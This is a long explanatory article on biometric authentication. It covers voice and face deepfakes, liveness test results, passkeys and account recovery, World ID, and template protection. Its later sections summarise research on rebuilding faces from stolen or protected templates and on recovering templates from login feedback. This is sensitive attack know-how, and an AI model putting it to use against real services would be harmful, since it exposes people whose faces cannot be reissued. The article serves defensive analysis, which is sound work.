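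Some banks are keeping voice identification but adding other checks. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes plans to combine voice with a PIN or a security question, along with deepfake detection. A PIN helps because the bank can replace it if it is stolen. A security question helps much less, since the answer may be among the personal details that the survey callers collect. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes banks exploring software that analyses a caller's voice in real time for signs of synthesis, usually alongside other checks.

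Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Connect Voice ID, its voice recognition service for call centres, in May 2025 and set May 20, 2026 as the end of support. Cloning may not be the reason. The fraud consultant Simon Marchand, quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, blamed Amazon for doing too little to make the product succeed.

Anyone who wants to keep voice checks needs software that can reliably detect synthetic speech. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, Deepfake-Eval-2024, from fake audio, video and images that circulated on social media during 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost roughly half of their AUC on this benchmark, and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious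 than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing scores 0.5, so a detector that loses half of a nearly perfect score is close to guessing.

These figures are only indirect evidence about a bank's phone line, because they cover more than speech and because a clip on social media differs from a phone call. Detection is probably no easier on a phone line, which strips out much of the detail a detector could use. Even 90% accuracy would cause trouble at a call centre. A detector that is wrong about one genuine caller in ten would flag 10,000 of every 100,000 genuine calls, probably far more than the number of fraudulent calls.

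NIST no longer accepts voice comparison. Temoshok and colleagues write that it "SHALL NOT be used", and they make no exception for systems that also detect synthetic speech. NIST's guidelines bind only US federal systems, so private banks can still use voice comparison.

The rule appears among the requirements on liveness checks without a stated reason, but the limits of the phone line are a likely one. A face check can run in an app on a phone that attests to its own hardware. A call reaches the bank as compressed sound from an unknown microphone, and the bank cannot tell whether a person spoke or a program supplied the audio. If a service cannot check for a live speaker, a public voice does little to identify the caller, and by this view's logic the service should stop relying on it.

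### Faces

Faces are a better case for the liveness view, and independent laboratories have tested liveness products for them. The laboratories report the share of attacks that the liveness check accepts and the share of genuine users that it rejects. Both rates measure the liveness check alone, while NIST's 0.07 target counts only fakes that also fool the matcher, so a system can score somewhat better on NIST's measure.

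In the earlier of two rounds of tests sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), testers made more than 1,200 presentation attacks on 21 systems, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Four systems stopped every attack. Against screens and printouts, the median system had an error rate of 2% and the worst 88%.

The newer results, published in 2026, cover six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active systems accepted few enough attacks to meet the DHS standard, but only one passive system did, and only two others came close. The passive system that passed, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Idemia Public Security's active system accepted 3.3% of attacks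 and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. An unnamed active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly too many to pass.

At Paravision's 1.7%, an attacker making ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 16% of the time, compared with 52% at NIST's ceiling. So good liveness checks exist, but buyers may struggle to find them, because DHS published both sets of results without vendors' names and a company with bad results has little reason to identify itself. One of the unnamed systems failed on 88% of screens and printouts.

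The share of attacks a check stops means little without the share of genuine users it rejects, because a check that rejected everybody would stop every attack. Howard and colleagues, who work at DHS and at a laboratory run by the contractor SAIC, measured only how often nine commercial passive systems rejected genuine users. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of them. The researchers photographed 634 volunteers on three phone models and counted a system as acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3% on every phone.

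| Condition | Systems that met the 3% limit |
|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guiding the user | 7 of 9 |
| Automatic selfie capture, without staff | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff guiding the user | 1 of 9 |

One system rejected nobody in office light but 66% of iPhone users in low light. The researchers estimate that a typical system with a 1.4% rejection rate in an office would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The tests took place in September 2024, so the vendors may have improved their products since, but people will still log in from poorly lit rooms.

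Errors accumulate when a service combines checks. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) summarises a DHS study of 3,024 combinations of a liveness check, a face matcher and a document check. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. If three checks each accepted 77% of genuine users and failed independently, together they would accept about 46%. SAIC sells testing, so it benefits if readers think the industry needs more of it, but it has no obvious reason to understate how well other companies' products work.

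Rejecting genuine users is a security problem as well as a nuisance, because the service has to let them in by another route, such as a call centre, and an impostor can try that route too.

All the attacks in these DHS tests were presentation attacks. Firc and colleagues tested injection attacks, using face swaps that replaced the impostor's face in real time. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, 36 of them genuine and 72 of them attacks made with two publicly available tools. The system they tested combined deepfake detection with random requests to move or gesture. It accepted two of the attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the genuine sessions (11.1%).

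The requests made attackers easier to detect. The detector's AUC was 0.988 over the active part of the session, against 0.878 when it analysed only the opening seconds, in which the user held still. Attackers also took longer to satisfy each request, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds depending on the tool, against 3.1 for genuine users. But that delay includes the time the tools needed to process video, so faster computers may shorten it.

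A request to move cannot show that the face is real, because the impostor is also a live person and can move when asked. It can only expose flaws in the forgery, and whether it does depends on the tool. One type of request made one of the two tools harder to detect than holding still did, although researchers had earlier reported that it worked against older software. Firc and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. With only 72 attacks, two of which succeeded, the real rate of accepted attacks could be close to 10%. All six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group.

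### Typing and other habits

If faces are public, so are habits such as typing rhythm. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes a coming kind of payment fraud in which the impostor sounds like a familiar customer and "types at a perfectly ordinary pace".

Banks can use typing data to catch automated logins or to notice that the wrong person is at the keyboard. A program that types like an average person defeats the first check. The second is harder to defeat, because the program would have to reproduce one customer's rhythm closely enough to fall within the bank's threshold, and ordinary typing is no evidence that it can.

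Liveness checks do not work well for behavioural traits. A camera can look for skin, but a keyboard or touchscreen records only times and positions, which software can generate directly. The service still has to determine whether the data was injected or came from a real person using real hardware. NIST's guidelines specify liveness checks for faces, fingerprints and irises, but not for typing or gait. The case for treating traits as public is therefore weaker for behaviour, even if nobody ever imitates an individual customer perfectly.

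### What would settle the dispute

Supporters of liveness checks have to believe that vendors can keep up with forgers without shutting out real users. Sceptics expect each new generation of forgery tools to beat the checks for a while, and expect banks to find out from their losses. Repeated independent testing against current generative models would show who is right, but a single test would not, because it measures one set of products against one year's forgeries.

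The existing tests do not yet form such a series. NIST's evaluation of passive face checks (NIST, 2023) covered only software that analyses conventional two-dimensional images. Nobody can tell from the published results of the two DHS rounds whether liveness checks are getting better or worse, because the scoring changed and the anonymous systems may be different ones.

A useful series of tests would use the same rules in every round but new forgeries. Each round would include injected video as well as masks and photos. It would report both error rates at the same setting, since vendors can improve one by worsening the other. The laboratory would have to keep its images secret. Howard and colleagues warn that developers can train on public datasets, which makes their products look better than they are.

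Test data can mislead in other ways. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports that differences in compression and resolution affected detectors' scores on GenImage, a collection of millions of pictures from eight image generators. A detector could score well on it by recognising the file format. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) warns more generally that good benchmark scores may not carry over to the media a deployed system receives.

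*DF26* (2026) is the right kind of update. It tests detectors on fully generated videos of public speaking from seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, whereas older collections concentrated on face swaps. It does not test liveness checks, and it will also go out of date because its commercial clips are a fixed snapshot.

Certification is changing more slowly. Services that Kantara certified under NIST's previous guidelines keep their certificates and can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to move to the criteria that cover injection attacks.

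## The case for using the trait only to unlock a replaceable key

A service that runs liveness checks has to judge pictures from equipment it doesn't own, even as forgeries improve. Advocates of on-device matching propose never sending the face to the service. Instead, the owner's phone or laptop compares the face or fingerprint with a template it stores. After a match, the device signs a message with a private key, and the service checks only the signature. If a thief takes the device, the service cancels the key and accepts a new one, and the owner can keep using the same face or fingerprint.

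Most people encounter this design as the passkey, a cryptographic key that a device stores and its owner usually unlocks with a face or fingerprint. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that promotes passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey, though some of them may not rely on it. Browsers follow *Web Authentication*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its third version became official on August 25, 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026).

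### From registration to replacement

When a bank customer sets up a passkey on a phone, the bank's server sends a random number, called a challenge. The customer approves with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and the phone generates a pair of keys and sends back the public one. The bank now holds an account record and a public key. A thief who steals this database can use the public key to check the customer's signatures but not to produce them, so the thief can't use the stolen data to get into accounts. The phone also generates a different pair for every site, as SentinelOne's *What Is WebAuthn?* explains, so the thief can't use the keys to match the customer's bank record with a record at an employer. Designers of protected templates work hard to prevent this kind of matching. An email address stored beside the key can still identify the customer.

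At sign-in, the server sends a fresh challenge. The phone checks the customer's face, unlocks the private key, and signs the challenge together with the address of the site that sent it, so a signature made for a fake site fails at the real bank. The server verifies the signature with the public key. According to *WebAuthn Level 3*, a guide for developers, the scan only unlocks the key, and "the signature is what authenticates you".

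NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the 2025 login guidelines, requires the challenge, the number the device signs, to be at least 64 bits long and the device to erase the face sample after the sign-in. An intruder in the bank's systems during the sign-in could copy the signature, but it would be useless because the bank will not use that number again. The session token, a temporary code that keeps the customer logged in, is a better target. Temoshok and colleagues warn that hijacking a session can do similar damage to defeating the login.

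If the phone is lost or stolen, whoever has it needs the customer's face or PIN to unlock the key. NIST accepts PINs as short as four digits but allows no more than ten consecutive wrong entries. Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN succeed once in 1,000 cases, and at the recommended six digits once in 100,000, although people rarely choose PINs at random. A good photo of the customer may work better than guessing if the phone's liveness check is poor. But the thief still needs that particular phone, so a leaked file of a million faces is of little use without the phones.

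When a customer reports a lost phone, the bank removes the public key from the account, and the phone's signatures no longer work there. The bank holds nothing a thief could use in the meantime. The lost phone still contains a face template, so someone who broke through its hardware protection would get one person's template. Cancelling is tedious because every service has its own public key, and a customer with forty passkeys may have to notify forty services.

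To replace the key, the customer signs in from a second device that already has a passkey and registers the new phone, which generates a new key pair. The bank replaces the old public key with the new one. The new phone makes its own template of the same face, and a breach of the bank would still expose only public keys.

Some passkeys make this step unnecessary by copying the private key to the owner's other devices through a cloud service such as iCloud or Google Password Manager. Device-bound keys never leave the hardware. Syncing shifts some of the breach risk from the bank to the cloud provider, which stores the keys to many accounts, usually encrypted. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) adds that relying on such a provider can conflict with a company's security policy or with regulation. NIST accepts synced keys at the middle of its three assurance levels but not at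 the highest.

### NIST's version of the design

Much of this is now policy for US federal agencies. Temoshok and colleagues require a physical authenticator alongside any biometric and prefer comparison on the device, though an agency may still match faces on its own servers. They also require a non-biometric alternative, which helps people whose biometric has been compromised as well as those the scanner can't read. A customer who learns that somebody has a good copy of their face can turn off face unlock and protect the same key with a PIN.

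Under the rules on lost keys, a service must be able to invalidate an authenticator as soon as its owner reports a suspected loss or theft. Staff should generally treat a lost device as stolen, and must treat even a broken one as compromised in case someone can still extract its secret. The owner needs only one authentication factor to report the loss, though signing in takes two. Temoshok and colleagues reason that leaving a compromised key active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. Replacing a key takes much more proof than cancelling one, which creates a problem for the design.

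### Where the face comes back

A passkey lets a service recognise a returning customer only while the customer still has a copy of the key, and someone who loses their only phone may lose that copy. Gomi, Leddy and Saxe (2019), in *Recommended Account Recovery Practices for FIDO Relying Parties*, warned that adoption would be limited without ways to recover accounts. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* lists the end of credential recovery as a benefit of passkeys, but it also lists the loss of credentials along with the device as a liability, which makes recovery necessary again.

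According to Microsoft, when an organisation has abolished passwords, an employee who loses every login method has to phone the help desk, where an agent checks the caller's identity by hand. The agent may have little more than the caller's voice to go on, and NIST no longer accepts voice as a biometric. Microsoft's Entra ID login system can now send these employees to an outside identity verification company instead.

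A remote identity check usually has the person photograph an identity document, hold its chip to the phone if it has one, and take a selfie for comparison with the document, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). The state's digital signature on the chip proves that the portrait is genuine, but not that the person taking the selfie is the person in the portrait. Establishing that depends on the face matcher and on the liveness and injection checks, all of which make errors. So a service that keeps faces out of ordinary sign-ins still relies on face matching when a customer has lost every means of signing in.

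The same happens when a customer opens an account. A passkey shows that the holder of a key has returned, but a bank also has to know who that person is, and it often checks this with an identity document and a selfie.

ETSI, a European standards body, has begun to address the weakness by requiring independent testing of injection attack detection for identity checks. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* explores a passive safeguard that uses the phone's motion sensors. A phone in someone's hand moves a little during a selfie, while forged video may come with no motion data or with data that are too steady. The experiments used stand-ins for attacks and were not a full evaluation under the European testing standard.

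NIST's own rules are the objectors' best evidence, because they give services a reason to keep the biometric data that on-device matching was meant to make unnecessary. Temoshok and colleagues call account recovery the weak point of many login systems, because call centres are expensive and cheap backup methods are often less secure. To recover an account at the highest level of both identity checking and login security, they require a biometric comparison with the sample that the service collected at in-person enrolment. At lower levels, repeating the identity check is one of several options, and a service that kept a good biometric sample may skip part of it.

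Attackers already exploit account recovery. ScrambleID's *Recovery and Fallback Playbook* cites warnings from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, about Scattered Spider, a criminal group whose members phone help desks and get logins reset. ScrambleID sells login products, but the warnings come from the government. In *Lost and Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Rao (2025) explains that the problem is hard to remove because a service has to help honest people who have lost their credentials, but a dishonest request can look the same as an honest one and the service can't verify which it has received.

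### Recovery without a face, and who pays for it

Defenders of the key design reply that central face matching is still avoidable, because a customer who loses one key but has a second doesn't need account recovery. Temoshok and colleagues require services to accept several authenticators per account and advise them to encourage customers to have at least two. Suppose a bank has 10 million customers and 5% of them lose a phone each year. If each has only one key, the bank faces 500,000 recoveries a year. If each has a second device with the same risk, and losses are independent, 25,000 lose both within the year, and many of those will have replaced the first before losing the second. But losses aren't always independent, since a burglary or a house fire can take both devices at once.

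The second device costs money. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) puts the price of a security key at $30 to over $100. Synced passkeys are often free, but they help only if the owner has another device that holds a copy or can still open the cloud account. Somebody who forgets the master password of a password manager may lose everything in it. NIST advises public services to let several people register the same device, such as a family phone. This helps households that share one phone, but losing it locks out the whole family.

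Recovery codes cost almost nothing. Under Temoshok and colleagues' rules, a saved code has at least 64 random bits, the service stores only a hash of it, and the customer prints it and uses it once. A service can also send a code of at least six digits, which expires after 10 minutes if sent by text message, 24 hours if sent by email and 21 days if sent by post within the contiguous United States. Since the service must stop after 100 consecutive wrong entries, an attacker has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. At the middle level of assurance, customers need two codes from different methods, or one code and an authenticator they still have.

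Codes can be hard to keep or receive. Someone who moves often is likely to lose the printed sheet and may have no postal address for a replacement, and a code sent by text won't reach someone who lost their phone number along with their phone.

The customer can also choose friends to vouch for them. BrightID, an identity app, offers this kind of recovery and points out that it needs no spare phone. IPTF, a group within the Ethereum blockchain project, describes a version in which a minimum number of the owner's chosen contacts must approve a new key. If three of five must approve, the owner can lose touch with two friends, and an attacker has to win over three. Existing systems then impose a delay of 36 hours to 14 days, during which the current owner can cancel, so a genuine owner may wait up to two weeks to regain access. The method also assumes trustworthy friends, and for a person escaping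 an abusive family, the obvious contacts may be the attackers.

An in-person check uses the face again, but more safely, because a clerk compares the customer with their passport and nobody needs to store a template. An impostor has to turn up in person for each victim, which rules out most attacks that rely on a leaked database. But the customer needs a passport, a branch within reach and time off work. The aid recipients for whom Stragapede and colleagues designed their system often have no identity papers.

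IDPro, an association of identity professionals, includes having no account recovery at all in its overview of the options. That is the safest choice against impostors, but it means honest customers can lose their accounts for good. Somebody with two phones, a passport and a nearby branch can do without central face matching, but somebody with one phone and no documents may have only their body left as a credential. Its great advantage is that they can't misplace it.

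### World ID: an iris first, then a key

World ID combines the two approaches. Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, built it to prove that an online account belongs to a person who has not enrolled before, without revealing who they are. World DAO's *World ID*, a copy of the project's white paper, argues that only iris recognition can establish uniqueness on a global scale. To enroll, a person visits a device called the Orb, which photographs their eyes and face. Afterwards, a private key on their phone produces proofs for websites and apps. World DAO says that as long as the key does not leak, nobody can learn the iris code from a proof or tell that proofs in two different apps came from the same person.

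A passkey could not do this job, because one person can create a thousand passkeys. To find duplicates, a system has to compare each new iris with all the earlier ones, so the trait must be checked outside the owner's phone at least once. UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?* reports the company's count of more than 18 million people verified by Orb. The University of Cambridge puts the odds of a false match at 1 in 13 billion per comparison for a strict threshold. If the matcher achieved those odds, a newcomer would have about a 0.14% chance of falsely matching one of the people verified and being wrongly treated as already enrolled.

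In version 2.0, owners recover a World ID by having their iris verified again. Worldcoin's *World ID Reset* explains that a person whose World ID is lost or stolen can return to an Orb once every 14 days to get a new one and invalidate the old one. World DAO adds that victims of fraud should be able to reset with their biometrics alone, and that this makes buying other people's IDs less profitable, since the seller can return to an Orb and cancel what they sold. Here it helps that the owner cannot permanently give away the trait. But anyone who could pass for the owner at an Orb could take over the identity, and the owner could not change the iris to stop them.

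Resets also weaken the promise of one account per person. After a reset, the owner looks like a new user to every app and can repeat an action that the app meant to allow once. At one reset every 14 days, a person could do this about 26 times a year. Worldcoin advises apps to ask for fresh verification periodically, and to add an email address or phone number so that owners can reconnect to their accounts. With a 30-day check, a person could hold two verified accounts for a few weeks but would keep only one. Adding an email address is sensible, but it gives an anonymous system an ordinary, traceable login.

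World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, moved closer to the passkey model. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the earlier credential belonged to a single device, while the new one is an account with several devices, replaceable keys and a recovery option. Coinlive reports that owners can appoint a "recovery agent" in case they lose their keys. A change of agent takes effect only after a waiting period, during which the owner can cancel it, according to the code documentation in docs.rs' *world-id-authenticator 0.9.0*.

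The phone app also keeps an encrypted backup, which the owner opens with a passkey, an account login or a key in Apple's iCloud Keychain. Tools for Humanity uses one outside company to store the encrypted file and another to hold some of the secrets that unlock it. According to Tools for Humanity's *Advanced Topics*, someone who has lost every way of opening the backup can wipe it and start another only if they still have the original phone.

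Critics object to World's iris scan more than to the keys. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* lists suspensions and investigations in Kenya, Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea. Kenya's High Court ruled that the project had collected citizens' biometric data illegally in 2023, and Spain ordered the deletion of all iris data collected there. Deleting the data protects people from a leak, but the system then cannot recognise them when they come back for a reset.

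The other complaint is inconvenience. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to sign up everyday internet users, and UC Today calls the Orb the biggest barrier to adoption by large companies. The company calls the Orb visit "a one-time process", as quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, but under the 2.0 reset rules people who lose their World ID must visit again. Version 4.0 adds a lighter Selfie Check for less sensitive uses, but it relies on the face again, and live faces are difficult to tell from forgeries.

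### Counting takeovers by route

Which weakness matters more depends on how often attackers take over accounts through recovery and how often through sign-in, so both sides could be right about the technology and still disagree. Published statistics do not separate the two. SentinelOne cites Verizon's 2026 finding that credential abuse played a part in 39% of all breaches, which shows that stolen logins are a large problem but not how the thieves got them.

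Suppose a service suffers 1,000 takeovers a year through stolen passwords and 100 through account recovery, and passkeys cut the 1,000 to 20. If recovery attacks stay at 100, total takeovers fall from 1,100 to 120, even though five in six now come through recovery. If attackers switch to recovery and succeed 1,000 times through it, the total is 1,020 and customers are hardly safer. To show whether passkeys helped, services would have to publish the number of takeovers by each route before and after introducing them, not just each route's share, along with the number of honest customers who never got back in.

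They would also have to show how each recovery attack succeeded. If impostors mostly talk help-desk staff into a reset, services can fix the procedure and keep the key design as it is. If impostors mostly get past a selfie check, the safety of passkeys depends on liveness detection, and a customer whose face has leaked is still exposed.

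## What a stolen template is worth, before and after reissue

Passkeys keep face templates off a bank's servers, but many services still store the templates. Supporters of reissue argue that a theft from one of these services does only temporary harm.

A thief with access to the system's internals can submit a stolen template directly to the comparator, an attack that reissue is meant to stop. The thief can also reconstruct a picture of a face from the template, a technique called template inversion, and submit the picture. The service then processes it with whatever network and token it currently uses, so replacing them makes much less difference. Template inversion results have improved a great deal since 2017.

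### Faces rebuilt from unprotected templates

*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) reported that almost all face recognition vendors, as far as its authors knew, stored templates without template protection. A few kept them in dedicated hardware, such as the secure chip in the iPhone X. The paper presented a neural network that rebuilt faces from templates.

In *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) compared that network with a newer method based on Arc2Face, an existing image generator trained on 42 million photos to draw a person from a template. Arc2Face accepts templates from only one recognition network, so the researchers added a small converter for the others. They fed each rebuilt face to a matcher set to a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% and counted how often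 the matcher accepted it as the right person. The table gives the results for templates from ArcFace, a widely used recognition network.

| Test photos | 2017 method, same network | 2024 method, same network | 2024 method, five other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBIO: 150 people, taken on mobile devices | 49% | 100% | 84–99.5% |
| LFW: 5,749 people, photos from the internet | 62% | 96% | 53–92% |
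| AgeDB: 568 famous people at different ages | 13% | 86% | 68–81% |

The last column is lower partly because the other networks are worse at recognising faces in general. The 53% on LFW comes from RepVGG, which accepted only 58% of genuine pairs of LFW photos at the same setting.

The RepVGG results also show that the test favours the attacker. RepVGG accepted 67% of the faces rebuilt from its own templates, a higher rate than for genuine users. This can happen because the matcher compares each rebuilt face with the template it was made from, while a genuine user has to match with a different photo.

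Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) report the two cases separately in *LBFTI*. Their method draws the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and skin with separate networks and combines them into a whole face. They trained it on 70,000 photos and, like the 2024 study, assumed that the thief can submit pictures to the network that made the templates but cannot look inside it. ArcFace accepted 99.9% of the faces rebuilt from its own LFW templates when it compared each with the original photo. The next table gives the harder cases, again at an FMR of 0.1%. The different network in the table is ElasticFace, which was not used in training.

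| Matcher | Photo it compares the rebuilt face with | LFW | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network | Other photos of the person | 95.1% | 33.0% |
| Different network | The photo behind the stolen template | 99.4% | 85.7% |
| Different network | Other photos of the person | 94.1% | 24.9% |

These rows are a fair guide to what a thief could do after a reissue. If a service responds to a breach by replacing its network and recomputing everybody's template from the photos on file, its situation resembles the middle row, where the rebuilt faces nearly always work on LFW and usually on AgeDB. If the service asks everybody for a new selfie instead, the bottom row applies. On AgeDB the new photo makes most of the difference, because changing the network as well only lowers the rate from 33% to 25%. On LFW neither change helps much. A new selfie probably helps a customer whose enrolment photo is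 ten years old, but not one who enrolled last spring.

The method's success rate depends on the network that made the stolen templates. With ElasticFace templates from the LFW dataset, it passed comparison with other photos of the same person about 74% of the time, whether the matcher was ElasticFace or ArcFace.

An attacker may have to fool people as well as software, for instance when a clerk reviews rejected logins. In a survey by Shen and colleagues, 85% of participants chose the *LBFTI* faces as more similar to the originals than faces from three older methods. The survey compared the methods but did not measure how often a clerk would accept one of the faces.

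### When the thief doesn't know the network

A leaked template database may not identify the software that made it, so a thief may rebuild faces with a method trained on the wrong kind of template. Shen, Xia and colleagues tested this case in *GMoE-FTI* (October 2026). Four earlier methods, all trained on ArcFace templates, did roughly no better than chance on templates from AdaFace, TransFace and other networks. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, matchers accepted about one rebuilt face in a thousand.

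Their own method combines five specialists, each trained on a different family of templates, and weights them by how closely the stolen template resembles each family. On unfamiliar template types it reached between 25% and 37% against the original photo, and about 15% to 17% against other photos of the person. Combining the specialists weakened it on ArcFace templates, where it reached 57% against other photos, compared with 98% for the best specialist.

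Keeping the network secret still hinders attackers, but less than it used to, and a network that ships inside an app is hard to keep secret. Bhatta and colleagues play down template inversion, arguing that it needs precise knowledge of a network's architecture and training. But the 2024 study and *LBFTI* needed only the ability to submit pictures and receive templates.

None of these experiments included a liveness check. The researchers gave the matcher the rebuilt face as a file, so the results apply to a service that cannot detect injected images. Their thresholds also allowed ten times the FMR of 1 in 10,000 that NIST requires, and a stricter threshold would lower the reported rates. Even so, a service that stored unprotected templates should treat their theft as a theft of photographs, which issuing new templates cannot undo.

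### Why a secret token flatters a scheme

Protected templates are supposed to limit the damage from theft, because the thief gets only a distorted version of the original. Many cancelable schemes do very well in tests, but those tests often measure something other than face recognition.

In a BioHashing system, a user's token determines how the software turns a face template into bits. Suppose the system's face network is broken and computes the same template for everybody. When a user logs in with their own token, the same template and token give the same 512 bits, so the match is perfect. When a tester compares two different users, their different tokens give strings that agree in about 256 positions, as expected by chance, so the system rejects the pair. The broken system makes no errors in the test, although it can't tell any two faces apart. Anyone who steals a token can then log in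 as its owner with any face.

The effect is less extreme in real systems, but it still inflated the scores of IBM's fingerprint matcher and of PolyProtect on the Ghanaian fingerprints. After a breach, a scheme should be judged by how well it works when the thief also has the token.

Protected templates often have reassuring recognition accuracy, as they did with BioHashing. Keeping the underlying information secret is harder. BioHashed templates still revealed most people's sex, and an attacker could invert nearly all PolyProtect templates at the largest overlap. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (2026) aims to make that scheme's templates harder to invert.

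Templates are hard to protect because a scheme must preserve much of their structure to keep recognition accurate. *BioDeepHash* (2024), which proposes its own protection method, cites an earlier finding that most schemes based on distance-preserving hashing are vulnerable to a "known sample attack". It also describes a statistical attack that recovered the stored key from fuzzy commitment, a scheme that hides a random key behind a noisy trait.

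Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel describe similar problems in their 2021 survey. In one study they review, researchers trained a neural network to undo fuzzy commitment on face templates, and concluded that the scheme was neither irreversible nor unlinkable. Another team tested the oldest idea in the field, warping the picture of the face before the network processes it. Some settings of the warp had little effect on the output of recognition networks, just as a change of expression has little effect. A service that reissued a template with a new warp of that kind would store almost the same template as before, so the team advised against the method.

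Some learned schemes cannot reissue a leaked template at all. The survey describes one in which a network produces the same code from every photo of a person, with no outside secret that the service could change to generate a new code.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) also reconstructed faces from protected templates. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) cites their result as a reason to doubt that template protection is sufficient.

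### Learning a template from yes and no

An attacker may be able to recover a biometric template without stealing anything from the database. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, assumed only that the attacker can feed templates into the system and observe whether each login succeeds. From enough of these results, they recovered the template with negligible error, and a generative network turned it into a detailed picture of the face. The system accepted these pictures more than 98% of the time.

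They say this applies to any protection method that keeps recognition accurate. An accurate matcher accepts templates near the owner's and rejects the rest, so its decisions reveal where the owner's template lies, however well the system hides the stored copy. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and reports that very little feedback is enough to break the protection. It lists homomorphic encryption, which compares templates without decrypting them, among the affected methods.

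Both attacks depend on how many results the attacker can get from the service. NIST's cap on consecutive failures limits that number, and a service that authenticates its sensors makes it difficult to submit stolen templates. These protections work only while the attacker has to go through the service. A thief who has copied a BioHashed template and its token can run the comparison on their own computer as often as they like. With homomorphic encryption, the thief cannot read the result without the secret key, so they have to keep querying the service, which can block them. This is a good reason to prefer encrypted matching where the key is well guarded.

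### Measuring whether two templates can be linked

Reissued templates are also supposed to be unlinkable. The usual way to measure this is to compare two sets of scores, one for pairs of protected templates from the same person but different tokens, and one for pairs from different people. If the two sets look alike, the scores can't be used to tell whether two templates come from the same person.

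The measure turns this into a number between 0 and 1. For each score s, it takes the probability that a pair with that score comes from one person and subtracts the probability that it comes from two people, assuming that both were equally likely beforehand. Negative results count as zero. It then averages these differences over all the same-person pairs:

D = Σ p(s | same) × max(0, P(same | s) − P(different | s))

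Suppose a tester scores 1,000 pairs of each kind and sorts them into three bands.

| Score | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 600 | 0 |
| Middle | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| High | 600 | 100 | 0.71 |

A pair with a high score belongs to one person with probability 600/700, or 0.86, and to two people with probability 100/700, or 0.14. The difference is 0.71. Since 60% of the same-person pairs fall in that band, the overall result is 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.43. Somebody holding both databases could link many of the records, but not all. PolyProtect's score on the Ethiopian faces was far lower.

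A low number is only as reliable as the comparison used to produce it. The tester usually scores the pairs with the system's own method, but a thief can choose a better one. Two sets of templates can look unrelated under an ordinary similarity score and still prove closely related once somebody finds the right way to align them. The dispute over switching matchers is about this problem.

### Results that outsiders can't repeat

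The survey by Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel also shows how little outsiders can check. In its table, 11 of the 40 entries tested irreversibility experimentally, and the rest relied on theoretical arguments or did not examine it. Only eight of the papers linked to code for the whole method and its evaluation. About a third did not clearly indicate where their face recognition network came from, and without the same network, other researchers cannot expect to get the same results.

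The photographs were a smaller problem. Of the 31 face datasets in the survey, 23 were still available, and the owners of most of the others had withdrawn them, usually for legal reasons. But researchers used more than half of the datasets in only one or two papers, so the results of different schemes are seldom comparable. The most popular dataset was LFW, whose pictures mostly show celebrities giving speeches or playing sport, unlike most pictures taken when people log in to a bank.

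Eight of the papers on learned protection also tested their networks on the same people used to train them, so the results can't show how well the schemes work for customers who enrol later.

Later evaluations are better. Melzi and colleagues and Stragapede and colleagues both reported results for the case where the secrets are stolen, and both sides of the argument over switching matchers have published their code.

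### Ten copies of the same network

A service could also reissue templates without a token, by changing the network. Bhatta and colleagues trained ten copies each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-100, and a vision transformer. They used the same photos and settings for every copy of a network, so the copies differed only in the randomness of training.

The ten ResNet-100 copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 97.49% on five standard benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.04 points, so a customer moved from one copy to another would notice no difference. The transformer copies varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and the researchers consider them less suitable.

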